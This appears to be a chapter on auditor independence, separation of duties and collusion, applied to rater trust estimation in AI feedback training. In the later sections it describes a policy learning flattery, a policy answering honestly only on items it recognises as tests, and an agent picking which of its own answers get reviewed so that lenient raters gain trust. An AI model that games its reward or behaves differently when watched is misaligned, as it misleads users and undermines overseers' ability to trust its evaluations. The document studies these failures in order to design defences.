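### Effects on reports and pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles in chimney gases. The repeat measurements showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit, whereas the colleges found only 19% in that range. A reading just below the limit avoids a penalty, and an auditor can report one without paying for a measurement.

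The next table compares auditors' reports with repeat measurements for all pollutants combined. The last row is in standard deviations, which put different pollutants on a common scale.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Excess share of readings reported within the limit | 28.8 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |
| Excess share reported just inside the limit | 27.0 percentage points | 8.5 percentage points |
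| Average under-reporting | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, but some remained. For suspended particles, auditors still reported 39% of plants as just inside the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. Under the new system, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit. That difference can't be due to more honest firms joining the new system. When the researchers compared each firm's errors against the repeat measurements, the result pointed the same way but was too imprecise to be conclusive.

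About 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, with similar rates in both groups. Adjusting for the kinds of plants that did submit one left the main result on false reports almost unchanged.

The researchers measured pollution themselves about six months after the last audits. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant. The size of the effect depends on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

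The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. Its records show that it threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where it was more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports gave plants a reason to change only where a worse report would bring a penalty.

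Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the effects might weaken over a longer period, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Which changes can be told apart

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much any of them would achieve alone. This includes random assignment, which took the choice of auditor away from the plant and is the change most like separating a trust estimator from the policy.

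Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee, or share it with the plant, and go on writing false reports. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers, which would weaken the effect of the measurements. And without the higher fee, randomly assigned auditors often wouldn't have been paid enough to cover the work.

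The bonus for accuracy began a year after the rest of the new system, so there is some evidence about its separate effect. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system had been falling, but at the start of the second year it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to trend. This is consistent with the bonus making reports more accurate. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed for those plants at the same time could have contributed.

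There is also tentative evidence that the risk of a repeat measurement had its own effect. When the colleges began visiting plants under the old system, auditors who had just had a reading repeated at one of these plants became more accurate at others under that system. The researchers could rule out that auditors became more honest simply because they had more money, because a firm that worked under both systems had the same total income whichever plant it was visiting, but its reports still differed between the two systems.

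### Ratings paid for by issuers or investors

Credit rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Some agencies charge the borrower, or issuer, for the rating, and others charge investors. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

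A difference in the two agencies' methods could produce a gap without any bias, but a constant difference wouldn't explain why the gap grew with the business at stake. The comparison therefore gives some evidence that payment matters, though weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned the companies or the payments at random.

Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Griffin and Tang of how two teams inside one agency assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of loans and other debts. The surveillance team was more accurate than the more business-oriented ratings team, and the difference between their assessments predicted later downgrades. This suggests that separation from the sales side can improve accuracy even within one company, although the surveillance team may also have had newer information.

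### Bias without intent

The Gujarat auditors who invented readings must have known what they were doing. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that such knowing distortion is the exception in company auditing, and that most auditors who slant their conclusions don't realise it.

The argument starts from psychological research finding that people who want a particular answer notice the evidence in its favour and look for faults in the rest. Studies of professional auditors have found the same tendency. Auditors also judge accounts that someone else has prepared, and people are more willing to approve another person's biased proposal than to make one themselves.

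Small concessions can build up. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice pass in the first year. In the second year, the client goes slightly too far, and objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation to avoid admitting the previous mistakes. By the fourth, the auditor and client are working together to hide what they have done.

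Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested part of this argument in experiments. Affiliation with someone who had a stake in the answer swayed participants' judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests they believed what they said.

If bias is unconscious, an investigator searching for an incriminating email may find nothing. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues therefore want to change the system rather than just punish individuals. They suggest requiring companies to change audit firms on a fixed schedule and legally protecting the internal groups that enforce professional standards. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, had such a group, but the firm's leaders overruled its recommendations on Enron.

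One reply is that audit firms have strong reasons to be accurate, since a scandal can ruin their reputation and expose them to lawsuits. Some economists add that a large firm can resist pressure because it doesn't depend on any one client. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues answer that lawsuits are distant and uncertain, while losing a client hurts immediately. And even in a large firm, a partner's career may depend on one account.

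The evidence on company audits is less clear than the argument for auditor independence. By 1999, consulting and other non-audit work brought in 66% of the major accounting firms' revenue. Some studies found that high consulting fees biased audits, but several others disputed this. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that there is only indirect evidence on whether clients' power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse.

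In a published reply, Nelson argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, answered that doing nothing was the greater risk. Their answer addresses what to do while the evidence is incomplete but doesn't supply the missing evidence.

The Gujarat experiment showed that the same audit firms report differently when their incentives change, but it could not separate conscious fraud from honest bias. It also casts doubt on rotating auditors as a remedy. Plants in Gujarat already had to change auditors after three years, yet false reports were common, perhaps because each plant could choose another lenient auditor.

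Judging a chatbot's reply usually leaves more room for interpretation than reading a pollution meter, so unconscious bias may be a bigger problem among raters than it was among auditors in Gujarat. A developer would probably miss this bias by asking raters whether they are being fair or by searching their messages for signs of cheating, but could find it by comparing their judgements with checks.

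### From audits to trust estimation

The parts of the Gujarat system have rough counterparts in the training of an AI system:

| In Gujarat | In AI training |
|---|---|
| Plant | Policy |
| Auditor | Rater |
| Auditor's pollution reading | Rater's score for an output |
| Repeat measurement | Check |
| Formula for auditors' accuracy | Trust estimator |
| Regulator's penalty | Loss of reward |

When plants choose lenient auditors, or when raters get more trust weight for giving higher rewards, judges gain influence by being generous. Random assignment breaks this link in an audit, and a developer can do the same by drawing raters at random for each output. This is fairly easy with paid annotators. It is harder when users rate their own conversations, because the policy's replies may affect which users come back and which of them leave a rating.

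Independence also depends on the team that appoints the raters. Suppose its manager earns a bonus when the policy's ratings go up. The manager may come to see strict raters as difficult and stop giving them work, without intending to weaken the test. The policy does not influence these decisions, but the effect on its reward is the same as if it had chosen lenient raters.

The second feature to copy is that the judge gains nothing by favoring either verdict. In Gujarat, auditors earned a flat fee whether a plant passed or failed, and later earned more when their readings matched the repeat measurements. The equivalent in AI training is a trust estimator whose objective is separate from the policy's.

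An estimator can overstate a rater's accuracy if it lets positive and negative errors cancel. The Gujarat formula averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the repeat measurements, counting readings that were too low as negative and those that were too high as positive. An auditor who under-reported one water pollutant by one standard deviation and over-reported another by the same amount would look perfectly accurate on the two together. A rater who scores flattery 0.5 too high and honesty 0.5 too low would look just as accurate under such a formula. Ghasemi and Crowley's method avoids the problem by ignoring the sign of each error.

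The Gujarat formula also changed how much auditors earned without changing how much the regulator believed them. A trust weight changes only how much a rater is believed. This protects the reward from an inaccurate rater, but a rater who never hears about the weight has no reason to improve. Developers who also want better ratings can link pay to accuracy, as with golden questions.

The trust estimator is also a judge, so someone has to re-check it too. A second team could take a random sample of raters, work out the right judgements for some of the items they rated, and see whether the most trusted raters were the most accurate. The team should not reuse the estimator's own checks, because any mistake in them would then appear in both results. As in Gujarat, its members should have nothing to gain from either outcome.

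Secrecy also helps. Plants knew when their auditor was coming and could run their pollution filters that day, but they didn't know when the colleges would come. Similarly, a policy that can recognise test items could answer those honestly and flatter users the rest of the time. The second team should therefore sample from the policy's ordinary work and not reveal which items it will examine.

The second team also needs enough authority for its findings to affect decisions. Arthur Andersen's standards group lacked that authority, and so did OpenAI's expert testers before the GPT-4o update.

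The accountants' list of threats applies to both the software and the people who run it. An estimator whose objective includes the policy's reward has the equivalent of a self-interest threat. One that judges raters against a reward model trained on their own scores has a self-review threat. Advocacy, familiarity and intimidation threats mainly affect people. An engineer who maintains the estimator may have promoted the policy in public, be close friends with its developers, or report to the manager who wants to launch it.

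### Where the comparison fails

An auditor in Gujarat could take a bribe, worry about losing a certificate or hope for more work. A learned estimator has only its data and a loss function, the quantity that its training minimises, so it cannot be bribed or deterred. Higher pay and the threat of losing a certificate may have made auditors more careful, but they would have no effect on the estimator.

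Someone who wanted a better verdict from an auditor would have to persuade, pay or threaten a person, but to get one from a learned estimator they would only have to change its training data or its objective. A policy can change the training data through its outputs alone, which rules about gifts and shareholdings do not cover.

Pollution is also easier to re-check than a chatbot's replies. Two engineers can measure the same chimney with the same equipment and get similar results, but there is often no instrument for deciding which of two replies is better. Unlike smoke, a reply can also mislead the people assessing it, the second rater as easily as the first, so repeating the judgement may only appear to confirm it.

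The largest difference is how the judged party adapts. A plant in the experiment had about six audit visits in two years, and responding to them might mean buying equipment or changing how it ran. Training can adjust a policy thousands of times against the raters' weighted scores. If the weights slightly favour some kind of bad answer, each update can make such answers a little more likely, even if nobody has noticed the error.

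Training can greatly amplify a small error in the trust weights. Suppose the error gives flattery a reward 0.05 higher than honesty, and the policy starts out flattering half the time. By the earlier formula for the effect of training, the policy will end up flattering about 62% of the time if β is 10. If β is 100, which makes the penalty for moving away from the starting policy ten times weaker, it will flatter more than 99% of the time.

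In Gujarat, false compliance reports fell by about four-fifths, and pollution fell even though some false reports remained. A trust estimator that removed the same share of raters' errors might not improve a policy's behaviour at all if training was strong enough to exploit the rest. Developers would need to keep testing raters on the policy's newest answers, where training is most likely to have found the remaining errors.

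## What separation of duties adds, and where collusion defeats it

An independent auditor, who has no stake in the result, can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company decides which accounts the auditor sees. *Separation of duties* addresses this by limiting what each party can do, dividing a sensitive operation so that no party can complete it alone.

### From two keys to a purchase order

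In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed "separation of privilege" among eight design principles for computer security. They credited Roger Needham with observing that a two-key lock is more robust than a one-key lock, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson set out security rules for businesses, which worry more about fraud and error than about the secrecy that concerns armies. The rules allow changes to data only through approved procedures, called *well-formed transactions*, and they require separation of duty, which divides those procedures among different people.

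When a company buys goods, for example, someone has to place the order, record the delivery, record the invoice, and pay. An employee who can do all four can invent a supplier and pay it for goods that never arrive. If a different person handles each step, whoever pays will find no record of a delivery, so the fraud needs an accomplice.

Separation of duties is now one of the controls in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). An organisation lists the duties that need separating and sets access rights to match. For instance, staff who control access to a system should not also run its audits. NIST claims only that separation helps against abuse "without collusion". A related control, dual authorisation, requires two people to approve the same action, and NIST suggests rotating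 who gives these approvals to make collusion less likely.

Under *static separation*, nobody may hold two conflicting roles. An employee who places orders cannot approve payments, and an administrator can confirm this by reading the list of roles. Under *dynamic separation*, one person may hold both roles but may not use them on the same transaction. Two managers could each place orders and approve payments, as long as neither approves payment for their own order.

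Dynamic separation suits small offices, but the system has to record who did what to each order. Nash and Poland describe a real commercial policy of this kind that the mechanisms in the US government's security criteria could not enforce on their own. Dynamic separation also lets two managers approve each other's orders.

### Dividing the feedback pipeline

Training on raters' feedback involves at least six powers:

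- choosing which outputs the raters judge
- choosing the raters
- judging the outputs
- writing the checks
- setting the trust weights
- updating the policy

The next table lists the pairs of duties that no single party should hold. A party can be a person, a team or a program. The policy and the program that updates it count as one party, because training reinforces any behavior that raises the policy's reward.

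| Powers to keep apart | What goes wrong if one party has both |
|---|---|
| Updating the policy, choosing outputs | Lenient raters never see the outputs they would misjudge |
| Updating the policy, choosing raters | Lenient raters get most of the work |
| Updating the policy, judging | The policy's own mistakes earn high scores |
| Updating the policy, writing checks | The checks cover only what the policy already does well |
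| Updating the policy, setting trust weights | Trust moves to generous raters |
| Judging, choosing outputs | Raters pick items they expect to get right |
| Judging, writing checks | A rater's mistake becomes the right answer |
| Judging, setting trust weights | Raters can raise their own weights |
| Writing checks, setting trust weights | The party can favour a rater by writing checks that rater will pass |

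Four parties are enough to keep these pairs of duties separate. The first updates the policy, the second judges the outputs, the third writes the checks, and the fourth draws the outputs, assigns the raters and sets their trust weights. The fourth can safely both choose raters and set weights because dropping a rater is the same as giving that rater a weight of zero.

Most of these pairs need static separation. In a small team, experts might both judge outputs and write checks, as long as no one writes the checks that test their own judgements. This dynamic version has the same weakness as the managers' office, since two experts could be lenient with each other. They could also share a mistaken belief and confirm it in good faith.

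Separating the trust estimator from the policy deals with only one row of the table. An AI agent that decides which of its own answers to send for review can still choose outputs. Suppose such an agent flatters half the time, and raters A and B start with equal trust weights. The estimator uses Ghasemi and Crowley's update with η = 0.5 and checks the raters against the expert's scores from the earlier example. In that example, B is slightly more accurate than A on honest answers and far less accurate on flattering ones.

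| Who picks the 20 answers to check | A's average error | B's average error | B's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimator, at random | 0.1 | 0.55 | About 1% |
| The policy, which sends only honest answers | 0.2 | 0.1 | About 73% |

The second result is above 69%, the point at which flattery starts to increase the policy's reward, so the policy can benefit from flattery just by choosing its answers. NIST warns that violations of separation of duties can span several systems, and advises organisations to consider all their systems together when deciding which duties to separate.

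### Side deals with a supervisor

Separating duties means a fraud requires more people, but those people may still collude. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses this with three parties: a principal who owns the business, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent. Only the agent always knows how easy the work is. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence of this, and can hide the evidence but not invent it.

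Suppose a job costs a contractor either 6 or 10. Without evidence of the true cost, the owner must pay 10 to be sure of getting the job done. If the true cost is 6, the contractor gains 4 as long as the supervisor keeps quiet, and so would pay up to 4 for silence. If keeping the bribe secret uses up a quarter of it, the supervisor is left with at most 3.

The owner can prevent the deal by offering the supervisor slightly more than 3 for evidence of a low cost. But the evidence saves the owner only 4, so the owner keeps less than 1. If bribes cost nothing to hide, the owner would have to offer the full 4 and would gain nothing from employing a supervisor. The owner could offer a smaller reward if the contractor gained less from silence. Tirole concludes that such coalitions can considerably weaken supervision and communication in an organisation.

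The agent could also pay the supervisor to stop looking. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add this possibility to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, and find that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. In the example with raters A and B, the policy gets a similar benefit without paying anyone, because the estimator still examines answers, but only ones that reveal nothing bad about B.

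*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) argues that splitting a supervisor's job can make collusion cheaper to prevent. Suppose a regulated firm may have two cost savings to hide. Hiding one is worth 2 to the firm, but hiding both is worth 10, because discovering either would cast doubt on the rest of its accounts. A single regulator who finds both can demand up to 10 for silence.

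Now suppose a different regulator looks for each saving. A regulator who has found one doesn't know whether the other exists. If it doesn't, silence is worth only 2 to the firm, so the regulator can't demand more than 2 without risking refusal. The government can keep both regulators honest by paying each slightly more than 2 for their evidence. That comes to about 4 in total, compared with 10 for a single regulator.

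Laffont and Martimort's result depends on the regulators demanding only what the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. In the example, a regulator willing to risk a refusal could ask for as much as 8, the value of hiding a second saving when the first is already hidden. Two regulators who share what they know could also act as one. If hiding each saving were worth 5 regardless of the other, splitting the job would gain nothing, since the two regulators could each demand 5.

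The risk of collusion is a reason to limit what each person running a feedback pipeline knows. Someone who writes checks without knowing which raters will face them can do little to help a rater who wants a better result. The same applies to an engineer who sets trust weights without knowing whether a particular change would help the next model launch.

### When a second approver made things worse

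Many organisations try to prevent corruption with the *four-eyes principle*, which requires two people to take a decision together. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it on 192 participants in Munich. Each round of the game had three stages:

1. A briber offers an official up to 12 units of money, and the experimenter triples the offer.
2. The official accepts or rejects it.
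3. An official who has accepted decides whether to return the favour. Doing so gives the briber 16 units, costs the official 4 and costs the public 24.

The public's losses fell on other participants or reduced a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds, and the instructions described the game in neutral terms.

In some sessions, two officials decided together. They first voted separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they did not agree after that, the honest choice won, so either official could veto a corrupt deal.

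| Officials | Deals that succeeded | Average bribe |
|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 3.2 |
| Two, each receiving the full tripled bribe | 47% | 3.6 |
| Two, splitting the tripled bribe | 42% | 4.2 |

Corruption rose with two officials, although if one official completes a quarter of deals, two deciding independently should complete only about 6%. The increase was statistically significant whether or not they split the bribe. Splitting it reduced corruption slightly, but by far less than adding the second official had increased it.

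Discussion was part of the reason. When each official received the full bribe, the officials initially disagreed in 32% of cases, and 73% of those disagreements still ended in a corrupt deal. Schikora classified 132 statements from the officials' messages. About 56% were arguments for a strategy to earn more from the briber over time, and only 12% mentioned the harm to others.

The officials' first votes were also more alike than chance would predict. Among pairs who each received the full bribe, both officials initially favoured the corrupt deal in 24% of cases. Including cases where they disagreed, each official favoured it about 40% of the time, so if they had voted independently, both would have favoured it only about 16% of the time. The officials had seen the same bribe and been through the same earlier rounds, so they had common reasons to vote alike before they discussed the decision.

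Participants in this game earned only about €14 on average. The game had no investigator, and a fixed cost of 4 units represented the risk of punishment. Participants also played ten rounds with the same partners, which gave them time to build trust. A real official might be more wary of a new colleague than these participants were of each other.

Other experiments give mixed results. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found more corruption when groups decided, among both bribers and the people they bribed. Its data (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015, *Converted data*) cover 504 students in Germany and China. Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, contrasts these two results with an experiment by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch. In that experiment, requiring two people to agree on the briber's side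 made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

A separate monitor has had a clearer effect. In an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026, *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*) found substantially less bribery when a monitor was present. They attribute the drop to participants expecting the monitor to expose corruption. The games differ too much for a direct comparison, but a second person seems to help more by reporting on a deal than by sharing its proceeds.

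Two managers who earn a bonus when a policy launches are in much the same position as Schikora's officials. Requiring both to approve a change in the trust weights would give each a veto but little reason to use it. One of the approvals would be safer with someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch.

### Collusion without an agreement

In these models and experiments, people can make and accept offers. Model raters that exchange messages with the policy might also do this, which is a good reason to keep them from communicating. But a policy and a trust estimator can produce the same result as a corrupt pair without any exchange, if leaving an error in place helps both meet their objectives.

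For example, suppose an estimator compares A and B with a panel of raters who share B's tastes, and trusts whichever is closer to the panel. The panel scores honest answers 0.6 and flattering ones 1.

| Policy's answers | Trusted rater | Policy's reward | Estimator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Honest | B | 0.6 | 0 |
| Flattering | A | 0 | 1 |
| Flattering | B | 1 | 0 |

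The last row gives the policy its highest reward and the estimator its lowest possible error. Neither can do better by changing alone, so this is a *Nash equilibrium*, and training doesn't push either away from it. The estimator doesn't benefit from the policy's reward, and the policy may have no information about the estimator. They make the same mistake because the panel's taste for flattery affects both the standard used to measure the estimator's error and, through B, the policy's reward.

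Suppose the earlier expert, who scores flattery at 0, replaces the panel. If the policy flatters and the estimator trusts B, the estimator's error is 1, which it can cut to 0 by trusting A. Trusting B would still benefit the policy but not the estimator. As long as half of the expert's checks involve flattering answers, A will look more accurate and the estimator will keep trusting A.

The usual remedies for collusion don't apply here, because the policy and the estimator have no bribe for an owner to outbid and no partnership for rotation to break up. A developer can instead list the errors that a policy might exploit and check, for each one, whether any component does worse on its objective while the error remains. If none does, adding another component judged by the same measure won't correct the error.

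Using a different kind of component may help. For software that filters data passing between secure systems, NIST recommends independent filters that use different code and supporting libraries, so that one fault doesn't disable them all. Learned raters with different code and libraries could still fail together, because models trained on similar data often make similar mistakes.

A developer can measure this with the same comparison that exposed Schikora's officials. Suppose two model raters each wrongly approve 20% of the flattering answers in a set of checks. If their errors were independent, only 4% of those answers would get past both. If 15% do, the second rater catches only a quarter of the first one's mistakes. The developer then needs a rater with different weaknesses, whether or not the two communicated.

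## When trust weights are learned together with the reward or the policy

A trust estimator that uses the policy as its standard for judging raters will share the policy's mistakes. Some recent methods do this through *joint training*, estimating each rater's reliability during the same run that trains the reward model or the policy. The developer then doesn't have to write reliability checks, and the resulting policies often score better on benchmarks. But an error in the policy or the reward model can lower the trust weights of the raters who would have corrected it.

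### The policy as yardstick

The design with the least separation comes from Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*. Their method trains a policy directly on preferences, as DPO does, but treats every recorded preference, or label, as possibly wrong. Each rater has a reliability η, the chance that one of their labels is correct. Training repeats these steps:

1. For each label, calculate p, the probability under the current policy that the reply the rater chose is the better one.
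2. Combine p with the rater's reliability, using Bayes' rule, to get a confidence w that the label is correct:

   w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

3. Update the policy, counting the label as a vote of size w for the rater's choice and 1 − w for the other reply.
4. Set each rater's reliability to the average confidence in their labels.

If w falls below one half, the policy learns mainly the opposite of what the rater chose. In practice, the method replaces the last step with a gradual update, in which each batch of training data moves a rater's reliability a tenth of the way towards the average for that batch.

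With DPO, p depends on how much more likely the policy is than the starting model to write each reply. Every label therefore begins with p = 0.5, and w equals η until training changes the policy. SimPO and CPO, a similar method, don't compare the policy with the starting model, so the starting model's tendencies affect the confidences from the first step.

The method lacks both kinds of separation. It trains the policy and sets the reliabilities with the same objective, fitting the raters' labels, and it uses the policy's probabilities to compute w.

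### How an accurate rater loses trust

Suppose the policy has come to prefer flattery. Rater A, who is always right, has labelled a set of pairs, half of which offer a choice between an honest reply and a flattering one. The policy gives A's labels a probability of 0.9 on the ordinary pairs and 0.1 on the flattery pairs. A's estimated reliability starts at 0.8.

On the ordinary pairs, w is 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97. On the flattery pairs, it is 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. The average, 0.64, becomes A's new reliability. If the policy stays fixed, the next two rounds lower it to 0.55 and 0.52, and it keeps falling towards 0.5, the reliability of a coin flip. Lenient rater B agrees with the policy on every pair, so all of B's labels have a probability of 0.9. B's reliability rises from 0.8 to 0.97, then to 0.997, and approaches 1.

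These changes affect what the policy learns next. The force with which a label pushes the policy towards the rater's choice is proportional to w − p, or to 1 − p in ordinary DPO. On a flattery pair that both raters have labelled, the pushes are:

| | Ordinary DPO | RE-PO, both raters at 0.8 | RE-PO after one round (A at 0.64, B at 0.97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's label, towards honesty | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
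| B's label, towards flattery | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Ordinary DPO pushes the policy back towards honesty until it rates the two replies equally. RE-PO also pushes the policy towards honesty at first, but after one update to the reliabilities it pushes the policy towards flattery. Once A's reliability reaches 0.5, w equals p, and A's labels no longer affect the policy.

The example keeps the policy fixed while the reliabilities change. If the policy learns quickly enough, A's labels may correct it before A loses much trust. But at the published setting, a rater's reliability moves about 65% of the way to a new average after ten batches containing that rater's labels, so there may be little time for that correction.

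### Reported gains

Cao and colleagues added their method to four training methods (DPO, SimPO, CPO and IPO) and used each to train a Mistral and a Llama model. On AlpacaEval 2, both the ordinary win rate and the win rate adjusted for answer length improved for every combination of model and training method. The adjusted win rate for Mistral with DPO rose from 28.5% to 35.5%, and the ordinary win rate for Llama with IPO rose from 41.6% to 48.6%.

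RE-PO was also compared with label smoothing, a simpler technique that assumes every label has the same small chance of being wrong. RE-PO did better in 13 of the 16 comparisons, so adjusting the confidence in each label separately seems to help.

These results provide little evidence about trust in raters, because the datasets don't record who made each label. Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as if one annotator with a single reliability had made them. They tested separate reliabilities on MultiPref, which does identify its annotators, and the adjusted win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral. The gains were similar with a second judge model. But they did not run MultiPref with one shared reliability, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from distinguishing between annotators.

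The size of the gain also depends on the settings. The seven-point gain for Mistral with DPO came from a starting reliability of 0.9. Starting at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave a gain of only two or three points. At the two slowest update speeds, the ordinary win rate fell slightly below that of plain DPO, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent across settings.

Some individual corrections look sensible. In one task, the model had to classify a text about a South Korean film by giving only a number. The answer labeled as preferred in the dataset gave the right number, but then invented and solved further problems, some of them wrongly. The rejected answer gave the number and a one-line explanation. The method assigned the dataset's preference a confidence of about 4%. In this case the trained model was more accurate than the label, and a method that didn't use the model would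 have missed the mistake.

### What the recovery theorem assumes

Cao and colleagues prove that the repeated updates converge to each rater's true reliability from any starting value. The theorem assumes that the policy is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the true preferences, so it already contains the information that the raters were supposed to provide.

The likelihood of a rater's labels has a single peak as η varies, provided the policy's probabilities aren't all exactly one half. The updates converge to that peak even if the probabilities are wrong. The proof needs calibration only to show that the peak lies at the rater's true reliability. In the example above, the estimate of A's reliability converges just as smoothly to 0.5, which is wrong. A developer therefore can't assume that stable estimates are accurate.

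In a controlled test, Cao and colleagues treated GPT-4o's preferences as the truth and trained a small model on labels from one or two simulated annotators. In both setups, they added noise to only one annotator's labels. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. Added noise is a favourable case, though, because it gives the policy no consistent wrong answer to learn, unlike a shared preference for flattery.

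The reliability estimates for MultiPref's annotators depend partly on the model being trained. With the same labels and starting reliability, training Llama typically gave a slightly narrower spread of estimates than training Mistral. Raising the starting reliability moved most annotators' estimates closer to 1 under both models. A group with clearly lower scores remained in every case. The paper describes its members as "systematically inconsistent with the model's evolving preferences", which is accurate because the method measures consistency with those preferences.

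The difference between the models is mild, and histograms can't show whether the same people scored badly under both. That would require comparing each annotator's two scores. If someone scored well under one model and badly under the other, at least one of the scores would reflect the model more than the person.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels. They did not see this happen with the two models in their main experiments, both of which had already been trained to follow instructions.

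### Learning a reward and signed trust

Other methods compare raters with a learned reward, which puts one step between the trust estimator and the policy. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) do this for a fixed set of items, with no policy involved. They give each item a reward and each worker a competence between −1 and 1, and estimate both from the workers' comparisons. A worker at 1 follows the rewards, one at 0 answers at random, and one at −1 tends to choose the worse item.

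The comparisons determine only the product of a worker's competence and the difference between two rewards, so doubling every reward and halving every competence would fit them equally well. Shejole and colleagues therefore fix the scale by convention. An older method, Crowd-BT, needed some items with known answers to set the workers' initial competences. Shejole and colleagues drop this requirement because such items are often unavailable or expensive.

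Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, apply the same idea while a policy is learning. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, trains simulated robots from comparisons between pairs of short behaviours. If ΔR is how much higher the learned reward is for the first behaviour than for the second, the chance that rater k prefers the first is

σ(α_k · ΔR)

Here σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and α_k is the trust value for rater k. If ΔR is 2, a rater prefers the first behaviour 88% of the time with a trust value of 1, 50% of the time with 0, and 12% of the time with −1. A negative trust value lets the method learn from a consistently wrong rater by reversing their answers.

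Training minimises the sum of two losses. Both use the ordinary penalty ℓ for giving a low probability to the preference that the rater expressed:

- Reward loss: the average of c_k · ℓ(sg(α_k) · ΔR)
- Trust loss: the average of ℓ(α_k · sg(ΔR))

Here sg stands for *stop-gradient*, an instruction in the training code to treat a quantity as constant when calculating how to change the model. The first loss therefore changes only the reward, and the second changes only the trust values. The code also treats c_k, which is larger for raters whose trust values are far from zero in either direction, as constant. If it didn't, training could reduce the first loss by cutting the influence of any rater whose preferences the reward predicts badly.

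Before using the trust values, the method squeezes them into a fixed range and rescales them so that the largest absolute value is 1. This keeps one very consistent rater from dominating the reward.

### Two rewards that fit equally well

The trust loss judges each rater by the current reward. Suppose A prefers an honest answer to a flattering one, B prefers the flattering one, and both have a trust value of 0.5. The direction and size of the next change, ignoring the learning rate and the rescaling, depend on which answer the reward currently favours:

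| | Reward favours honesty by 1 | Reward favours flattery by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in trust for A | +0.38 | −0.62 |
| Change in trust for B | −0.62 | +0.38 |

The raters' choices are the same in both columns. Hosseini and colleagues say that this dependence on the reward is unavoidable in their method.

Reversing the sign of both the reward and every trust value leaves each product α_k · ΔR unchanged, so the probability of every preference also stays the same. A reward that favours good behaviour therefore fits the data exactly as well as the reversed solution, in which good behaviour scores badly and the reliable raters appear to be adversaries. A policy trained on the reversed reward would learn to do the opposite of what the reliable raters want.

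The starting values have to break the tie. In the "stabilised" version, the reward starts at zero for every behaviour and all raters start with equal trust. The first update therefore weights all raters equally and moves the reward in the direction that most of the consistent raters favour. The trust values then separate. The "standard" version starts from a random reward with large differences between behaviours.

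To test this without a policy, Hosseini and colleagues simulated four raters and counted how often the learned reward had the right orientation over 200 runs:

| Raters | Stabilised start | Standard start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

The last two rows describe the same setup with the true reward reversed, which turns one reliable rater and three adversaries into three reliable raters and one adversary. The 62.5% therefore also estimates how often the standard start produced a reversed reward when three raters were reliable. Together with the 36%, this accounts for nearly all the runs, and the learned reward was reversed more often than it was correct.

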